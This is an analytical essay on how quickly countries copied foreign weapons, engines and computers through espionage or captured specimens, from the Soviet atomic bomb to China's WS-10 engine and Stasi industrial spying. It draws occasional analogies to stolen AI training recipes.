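| Work | People, roughly |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe | 200,000 |
| Finding and mining uranium in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
| The weapons laboratory and the plants for nuclear material | 100,000 |

About half of these people were looking for uranium or mining it. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people worked on the bomb. Holloway's total of over 600,000 is for a year later, and it is probably more reliable because it comes from Soviet records.

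The plants were slow to build. An experimental reactor started in December 1946, and a larger one for making plutonium started in June 1948. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with the reactors and with enriching uranium delayed it. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb, which was about as powerful as those dropped on Japan, on 29 August 1949. The test was two years behind the Soviet plan, but it still seemed alarmingly quick to Americans.

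Peierls pointed out that the Soviet crash programme had taken four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project. The Soviet project was no faster even though it had a detailed description of a working bomb. But the war had devastated the Soviet Union, and its industry was much smaller than America's, so the project would probably have taken longer without the description.

### How much time did espionage save?

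Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without the intelligence. Counting from August 1949, the intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months. The range is wide because the estimate is a judgement about something that didn't happen. Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, but by then they had learned a great deal from building the copy, so the test doesn't show that they would have managed it by that date without help.

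The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had produced the bomb, and suggested that some intelligence officers had exaggerated their own part. Both sides wanted the credit, so Khariton's evidence is most convincing where it goes against his interest, as when he told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

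Part of the difficulty is that a bomb needs both a design and nuclear material, and whichever takes longer decides the date:

date of the test = the later of (design ready, material ready)

Suppose that the plutonium takes 48 months in any case, and that the design takes 70 months without spies and 40 with them. The spies shorten the design work by 30 months, but the test comes only 22 months sooner because the plutonium isn't ready until month 48. Even a perfect set of drawings on the first day would not make the test any earlier. These numbers are invented, and the real spy reports also helped Kurchatov choose among ways of producing the material, so they probably shortened both kinds of work. But the example shows why a leak can save years of research and still bring the finished weapon forward by much less.

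### A leak that misled

The hydrogen bomb shows what Soviet scientists could do once they had caught up. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the ideas for the bomb that American scientists had discussed two years earlier. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem. Yakov Zeldovich's group saw the material from Fuchs, but Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not.

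Zeldovich's group worked out a design, but Tamm's group checked it and concluded that it would not work. The leaked American ideas had also turned out to be misleading. Sakharov then proposed a different approach, which Soviet scientists tested in August 1953. In November 1955 they tested a much more powerful bomb that resembled the American one. Holloway believes that they reached this design independently. Just before the test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same principle.

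Two groups are far too few to prove that the leak did harm, and Sakharov might have had the better idea in either group. Still, stolen plans can include mistakes that their owner has not discovered. Someone who stole an AI company's plans for its next model could have the same problem, and would have to use processors for experiments to find out which ideas were wrong.

### Britain's bomb

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had people who had helped to build the original. In another interview at the Nuclear Museum, the historian John Earl Haynes describes the scientists whom Britain sent to Los Alamos and other American sites as a very high-level delegation. They brought home experience as well as facts. Britain also had Fuchs, who worked at its atomic research centre after the war until his arrest in 1950.

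The United States ended most of this cooperation by law in 1946. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, after five years and nine months, compared with four years for the Soviet crash programme.

Experience alone did not determine how fast a country built the bomb, since Britain had Los Alamos veterans and still took longer than the Soviet Union. Britain also had to build reactors and plants for plutonium, and it was poor after the war and had no intention of spending on the scale of Stalin, who had told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." MacKenzie and Spinardi count Britain among the countries that had to redo much of the American work, which suggests that memory and notes did not contain everything needed either. The veterans may still have been important, since Britain might have needed several more years without them.

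### The K-13 missile

On 28 September 1958, during fighting over the Taiwan Strait, a Taiwanese pilot hit a Chinese MiG-17 with a Sidewinder, a new American heat-seeking missile. The missile stuck in the aircraft without exploding, and the Chinese removed it after the MiG landed. The Soviet Union then persuaded China to hand over a captured Sidewinder.

That is the usual account, but Air & Space Magazine says the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the Sidewinder so faithfully that their version, the K-13, had the same part numbers. A Swedish colonel who spied for the Soviet Union leaked information about the missile, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the Chinese specimen. The matching part numbers don't prove that the Soviets had the plans, because manufacturers often mark part numbers on the parts themselves. Soviet engineers may have had both the missile and some documents.

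The Soviet Union had put an air-to-air missile into service in 1957, but the missile had to follow a radar beam from the aircraft that fired it. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) says the Sidewinder had a much smaller homing head and better steering and stabilisation than Soviet missiles. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer at the bureau that copied it, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

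The K-13 entered limited service in 1960, about two years after the capture, though some accounts say 1961. It was such a close copy that when Western forces later obtained some, they found they could swap parts with a Sidewinder and either combination still worked. The first mass-produced version, however, reportedly took about twice as long as the original to get ready to fire. By the late 1960s, Soviet engineers were developing a version roughly equal to an improved American Sidewinder.

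They learned so much from this specimen partly because it was small and complete. A team could take the whole missile apart and see how the pieces worked together, without having to guess at a missing section or decide whether a spy was telling the truth. The engineers had also tried to build such missiles themselves, so they could compare each American solution with their own. Without that experience, they would have seen that the homing head was small but not what was clever about its design.

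China's experience supports this. It had the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did, but took about nine years to copy the captured missile, compared with about two for the Soviet Union. China successfully tested its version, the PL-2, only in 1967, after the Soviet Union had given it the K-13's technology in 1962. China's political upheavals may explain some of the delay.

### Quick copies and slow ones

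| Copy | Main starting point | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Complete aircraft | Order, June 1945, to first flight, May 1947 | 1 year 11 months |
| K-13 | Complete missile | Capture, September 1958, to limited service, 1960 | About 2 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Spies' reports | Crash programme, August 1945, to test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | People who had worked on the original | Decision, January 1947, to test, October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
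| PL-2 | Complete missile, then Soviet help | Capture, September 1958, to successful tests, 1967 | About 9 years |

These times depend on the start date chosen. The Soviet atomic project took almost seven years if counted from Stalin's order of September 1942. All five copies also succeeded, and people write less about failed ones, so most attempts may well go worse.

The two fastest copies started from complete, working specimens. Engineers who have a specimen can settle a disagreement by measuring the specimen or testing their copy against it, while Khariton's team had to decide whether to believe a report. But China also had a specimen and copied it more slowly, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had built large bombers, American engines and guided missiles before it copied the B-29 and the Sidewinder, and this experience made the specimens much more useful.

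More complex weapons did not always take longer to copy. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts and the Sidewinder had far fewer, yet each took about two years to copy. Stalin made up for the difference by putting hundreds of factories to work on the bomber. Each factory could copy its own parts, so most of the parts could be made at the same time.

Work on the atomic bomb was harder to divide in this way. Miners had to find uranium before a reactor could run, and the reactor had to run before anyone could extract plutonium from its fuel. Adding people could speed up each step, but the project still had to complete every one. An AI developer who steals a training recipe but has too few processors is in a similar position to Kurchatov in August 1945.

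Such shortages can end sooner than the leading country expects. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. Within a few years the Soviet Union had found as much uranium as it needed. Advanced processors may be harder to get, because a country has to buy them, smuggle them or learn to make them, whereas it can prospect for uranium.

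## What did the copying of engines, computers and industrial secrets show?

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union began producing a copy of a British jet engine about two years after Britain agreed to sell it some of the engines. China needed more than 20 years to get the WS-10, its first modern fighter engine, into regular service, although its engineers had foreign engines to study for most of that time. The Soviet engineers had a much simpler engine to copy and more of the experience their engine required.

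### The Nene

Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in 1944, and it was soon one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. In September 1946 the British government, which wanted export income and better relations with Moscow, let the company sell a few dozen Nenes and smaller Derwents to the Soviet Union. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau measured the Nene and designed its own version, the RD-45, which was in production by 1948. Within a few years of the sale, the MiG-15 fighter had flown with the copy and then with Klimov's improved version, the VK-1, which had almost a fifth more thrust than the Nene. MiG-15s were fighting American jets over Korea by the end of 1950.

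The Nene was a simple engine. One spinning wheel compressed the air, fuel burned in nine chambers, and the hot gas drove a single turbine wheel. Soviet factories had made aircraft piston engines for years and were already producing copies of captured German jet engines. The hardest part to copy was probably the nickel alloy of the turbine blades, which stays strong when hot. Soviet metallurgists had to develop an equivalent.

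According to a popular story, Soviet visitors to Rolls-Royce wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings from the factory floor. Even if this is true, the shavings can't have mattered much once the Soviets had complete engines, since the blades contained the same metal.

The American company Pratt & Whitney, which had a licence to build the Nene, began delivering its own version in late 1948. The Soviet Union had only the engines, yet it was about as quick. The comparison is rough because the two governments had different priorities, but it suggests that in the 1940s a good engine maker could learn most of what it needed from a finished engine.

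### What an engine on the bench does not show

In a modern fighter engine, the gas that reaches the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because cooling air flows through tiny channels inside them, and because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of metal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and hot blades made of it tend to stretch and crack along the boundaries between the crystals.

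A copier can saw a blade open, measure the channels and analyse the alloy, but still won't know how to make another.

| Part of the work | What a copier can find out from the engine | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | The elements and their proportions | How the maker melted and purified the metal |
| Blades | Shape, cooling channels, direction of the crystal | How fast to cool the mould, and how to spot a bad casting |
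| Gaps between moving parts | Their size in this engine | How much they can vary, and which machine tools can hold them to that |
| Service life | The wear on this engine | Which parts fail first in a thousand others |

A copier can have a working prototype and still be years away from affordable production because its factory has to throw away too many parts. If a blade goes through ten manufacturing steps and 95% of blades survive each one, 60% reach the end. If only 80% survive each step, 11% reach the end, and the factory has to start about nine blades for every good one.

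Small errors matter more in jet engines now than they did in the Nene's day. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) quotes an engineering source saying that a variation of a tenth of a millimetre can significantly affect whether the parts of a turbofan work together. Gilli and Gilli add in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can get that evidence by taking an engine apart.

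Sometimes a copier knows how to make something but lacks the tools. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. According to Gilli and Gilli, Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, with controls from Norway, in breach of Western export rules. People still dispute how much these machines quietened Soviet submarines, but the stolen information was of little use in production without machines that accurate.

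### The WS-10

China had made jet engines for decades before it tried to build a modern one. In 1956, with Soviet drawings and advisers, a factory in Shenyang began making its own version of the VK-1, which was based on the Nene. In the 1970s China bought a licence for a British turbofan, the Rolls-Royce Spey. China began work on the WS-10 in the late 1980s. Western accounts often trace the engine's core to the CFM56, an airliner engine that China had bought in small numbers. From the 1990s Chinese engineers could also study the Russian engines of the Su-27 fighter.

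China's copy of the Su-27 shows how hard it is to copy an engine. China assembled the aircraft under licence, then broke the agreement in 2004 and built its own version, the J-11. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that at one point the Chinese engines needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27. An aircraft flown 200 hours a year would need almost seven overhauls per engine each year, instead of one every two years. The Chinese engine worked, but an air force could hardly have relied on it in a war.

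Money alone didn't solve the problem quickly. China spent about $22 billion on a domestic fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 one of the more advanced engines it was developing for its J-20 stealth fighter exploded in a ground test, and by 2018 the engineers reportedly still hadn't found the main cause of the engine's problems.

### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that the difference between the two engines reflects a general change. Imitation is cheaper than invention only if the copier can easily build up the necessary skills and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. In their view, both conditions held around 1900, but the growing complexity of weapons has since weakened them. Modern weapons also depend on knowledge that is tacit or spread across thousands of employees. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, so a defector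 could bring only a fraction of what they knew.

By one estimate, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These figures probably depend on the definition of a component, since the B-29 of the 1940s had about 105,000 parts. The growth in software is clearer, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

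Their main evidence is a comparison of two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval leaders had ignored reports of the new design and held back research on turbines. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

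China had far more help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. But China's J-20 fighter, which entered service in 2017 after about 20 years of work, was still inferior to the American F-22 of 2005. The J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engines were too weak.

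These cases were chosen because China had most of the advantages that should make copying easier. But Germany already had some of the world's best makers of steel, guns and chemicals, whereas China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet types of combat aircraft. Comparing the two cases therefore can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of what each country could already do.

Japan is a better comparison, although the article gives it less space. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had American help with its F-2 fighter. Yet the F-2 was no better than the American F-16C on which Japan had based it, and cost at least twice as much. A weak industrial base can't explain that, although the high cost could partly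 reflect the small number of aircraft Japan bought.

The paper's cost figures are less convincing. It compares an estimated $100–120 million for each J-20 with $143 million for each F-22 and concludes that copying saved China 14 to 20%, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30%. More importantly, the price of one aircraft is a poor measure of what copying saves, because most of the savings should come in research and development.

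The evidence on the J-20's electronics is also thin. Little was known publicly about its radar and software, so Gilli and Gilli used Chinese reports of trouble with the flight controls to infer that they were poor. That is a reasonable guess, but a country can be good at one kind of software and bad at another.

### Replies, and China since 2019

One reply, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepts that the argument is strong for very advanced systems but points out that many important weapons are easier to master. The article it answers barely covers how missiles spread, for example. The reply also notes that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies. This weakens the comparison with the F-22, since a rival that already makes good guns and armour can copy a new arrangement of them much faster than it can learn to make a new kind of engine.

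A copier may not need to match the original. Slightly worse fighters can be good enough if there are many of them, or if they carry good missiles and fight close to home. The J-20's differences from the F-22 might reflect what the Chinese air force wanted as well as what its engineers couldn't copy.

China has made considerable progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. They took it as a bad sign that three of the four J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show flew with Russian engines. At the 2021 show, J-20s flew with Chinese WS-10s, and later production aircraft have used them too. National Security Journal's *The J-20 "Mighty Dragon"* puts the number of J-20s in service at more than 300, well above the number of F-22s the United States built. An air force is unlikely to buy hundreds of fighters with engines that need an overhaul every 30 hours, though the number in service doesn't show how good the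 J-20s are.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argued that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the usual cost, not that it would fail. The WS-10 engine supports the claim about time, since it took two decades of failures, and it also took a great deal of money. The paper's prediction that China would not erode America's technological lead "any time soon" looks weaker now than it did in 2019.

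### Why the Soviet bloc copied IBM

IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964. They came in several sizes but ran the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. Soviet computers came from several rival design teams, and programs written for one type generally didn't run on another.

In December 1969, after two years of argument, the Soviet authorities chose the System/360's architecture for a new family of computers, which they would build with their East European allies. Several leading designers opposed the choice, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was the best Soviet computer of the time. The alternatives included a Soviet design and a partnership with the British company ICL.

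The engineers needed machines that followed the same instructions as IBM's and gave the same results, which they could build without copying IBM's circuits. IBM described those instructions in manuals for its customers. Its programs would then run on the new machines with some adaptation. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's main operating system for the System/360, estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years. The Soviet bloc got most of that work with little effort, along with compilers and business programs that it had few people to write.

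The first machines of the new ES family went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM had delivered its first System/360. By then IBM was selling the next generation, System/370. The Soviet bloc's version of that followed in the late 1970s, seven or eight years behind IBM's, so the lag had hardly changed.

Anyone who waits for each new product before starting to copy it will always be behind by at least the time copying takes. But using IBM's architecture did not force anyone to stay behind. In 1975 the American company Amdahl, founded by one of the System/360's chief designers, delivered a computer that ran IBM's programs faster than IBM's own large machines. Japanese companies later did the same. They could make excellent chips and knew the architecture well enough to improve on it. The Soviet bloc had more trouble with components, especially the disk drives that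 IBM's software needed, because manuals were not enough to produce them.

Historians and participants still disagree about the decision, including two men who spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument. Boris Malinovsky, a computer designer who wrote a history of Soviet computing, considered it a serious mistake that broke up good teams and turned designers into imitators. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who later led the ES programme, defended it as the only realistic way to give the civilian economy many compatible machines and the software to use them.

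Copying harmed domestic design, but critics can exaggerate the harm. Factories kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute went on to design the Elbrus computers, mainly for the armed forces. The Soviet Union was also behind before 1969, most of all in components and software. A Soviet architecture would have needed the same disk drives, as well as programs written for it. The decision to copy probably helped ordinary users for a decade and made it less likely that the Soviet bloc would ever lead.

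East Germany had started earlier. By 1970 its experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including a System/360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. The historian Kristie Macrakis counts this among the early successes of East German spying, according to an article quoted by OODA Loop. She thinks the method failed in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced chips.

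East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, supplied the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena with technology for a one-megabit memory chip, but the country never made the chip in large numbers. The head of the company asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986. The Stasi delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a sample in June and more of the technology in September, the same month the company presented its first sample chips.

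### What 151,627 reports were worth

Stories about single products can't show whether spying is worthwhile overall, because people remember the great successes and failures. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured the effect of spying on most of East German industry. They used a Stasi database of the scientific and technical reports that informants in the West sent.

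A working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the method in detail. The database held 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, and Stasi staff had added keywords to each item. The economists sorted the 2,000 most common keywords by industry, which let them assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industries. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers, electronics and office machines. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

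For each industry they then estimated total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain:

A = Y / (K^0.33 · L^0.67)

Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. They compared the reports an industry had received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three:

change in gap = −0.049 · (reports / output) + other factors

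The gap is measured in logarithms. The other factors include patent applications, the size of the initial gap, and anything that affected a whole year or made one industry permanently different from the rest. A typical difference in the flow of reports (one standard deviation, or 1.4 reports per million euros of output) narrowed the gap by 0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The published article puts the effect at 7.3 points.

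This correlation could be misleading. The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that East Germany already expected to improve. Or West German industries that were advancing quickly might have had more to steal, which would hide some of the benefit. To address this, the economists first used only the variation in reports that they could predict from where informants worked in 1970, before later changes in East German plans. They then used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had presumably retired or changed jobs for reasons unrelated to those plans. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

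They also checked whether the reports predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and each of 18 other countries that didn't receive the reports. Only Luxembourg's result was significant at even the weakest usual level, and it had the opposite sign. One significant result in 18 is no more than chance would produce. Leaving out computers and electronics lowered the main estimate only slightly, from 0.049 to 0.043.

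The published article concludes that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15% (1 / 0.867 = 1.15), worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. That is a large return for a Stasi department with about 260 full-time staff, even allowing for its informants and the cost of using what they sent.

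The total effect of spying is less certain than the effect of each report. In the 2017 version, West German productivity was 189% higher than East German in 1989, and would have been about 195% higher without spying. East Germany's relative productivity would therefore have been only 2% lower without spying. The effect of a typical difference in reports hardly changed between the versions, so the total seems to depend heavily on how one adds up the industries. The data also cover only 16 industries, and converting a planned economy's prices into euros takes a lot of judgement.

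Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality reports, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. Electronics, which received most of the reports for two decades, gained but remained far behind. By the 2017 estimates, its productivity was about 19% of West Germany's in 1989 and would have been 15% without the stolen information.

### What happened to East Germany's own research

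Glitz and Meyersson also found that spying tended to displace ordinary research, which they measured by patent applications. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company can't easily patent something it has stolen, and its engineers may have learned a great deal while adapting foreign designs. Still, the result fits Macrakis's view that secrecy and copying damaged East German science. She considers the programme a failure in the end, while Glitz and Meyersson call it a success.

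The economists and Macrakis are partly answering different questions. The economists compare East Germany's performance with how it would have done without the stolen reports, while Macrakis judges whether the country became a technological leader. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for leading. Neither analysis shows what East Germany would have achieved by putting the money it spent on espionage into its own laboratories and training engineers.

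The Soviet Union seems to have got less from its industrial spying. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that the country continually struggled to use what it stole, and that its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. No comparable database exists to measure this. The Nene engine shows that results could vary greatly even within one country.

### Absorptive capacity

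In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a name to the ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, understand it and put it to use. They argued that this ability depends mainly on related knowledge that an organisation already has, and that doing research is one of the main ways to acquire it. Research therefore produces new results and also makes it easier to use other people's. Their model can be written as

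z = M + γ · (θ · S + T)

Here z is the knowledge a company gains, M is its own research, S is its competitors' research, and θ is the share of S that leaks out. T is knowledge from other sources, such as universities. The company's absorptive capacity, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more γ depends on the company's own research.

Suppose a company does 40 units of research and can absorb half of the 100 units of outside knowledge available (γ = 0.5). It gains 40 + 50 = 90 units of knowledge. If it cuts its research to 20 units because stealing seems cheaper, and γ falls to 0.3, it gains only 20 + 30 = 50. Cutting 20 units of research therefore loses it 40 units of knowledge. These numbers are invented, but they show how spying that displaces research can reduce the value of later spying.

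| Copier and product | Related experience | What it still had to develop or obtain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Dreadnought | Steel, guns, a decade of warships | Turbines, long-range aiming | Matched in 3 to 5 years |
| Soviet Union, Nene | Piston engines, copies of German jets | A heat-resistant alloy | In production in about 2 years |
| Soviet bloc, System/360 | Its own computers | Better chips and disk drives | In production about 7 years after IBM |
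| China, WS-10 | Older Soviet engines, a British licence | Precise casting, long tests for reliability | More than 20 years |
| East Germany, one-megabit chip | Simpler chips | Large-scale precision manufacturing | Samples only |

The idea also helps with the dispute over complexity. In the model, copying gets harder as the knowledge gets harder to learn, and Gilli and Gilli say this has happened with weapons. A country can compensate by building up its own research and industry, as China has done with engines, but that requires much of the spending it hoped to save by copying.

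A fair test of absorptive capacity has to measure it before the copying starts. Otherwise, any success can be explained by saying that the copier must have had it. Glitz and Meyersson came close to such a test, because they could see how productive each industry was before the stolen reports arrived. For a single copier, the best evidence is probably what it has already built without help. By that standard, a company that has trained a good reasoning model of its own should get far more from a rival's stolen training recipe than one that has only run other people's models.
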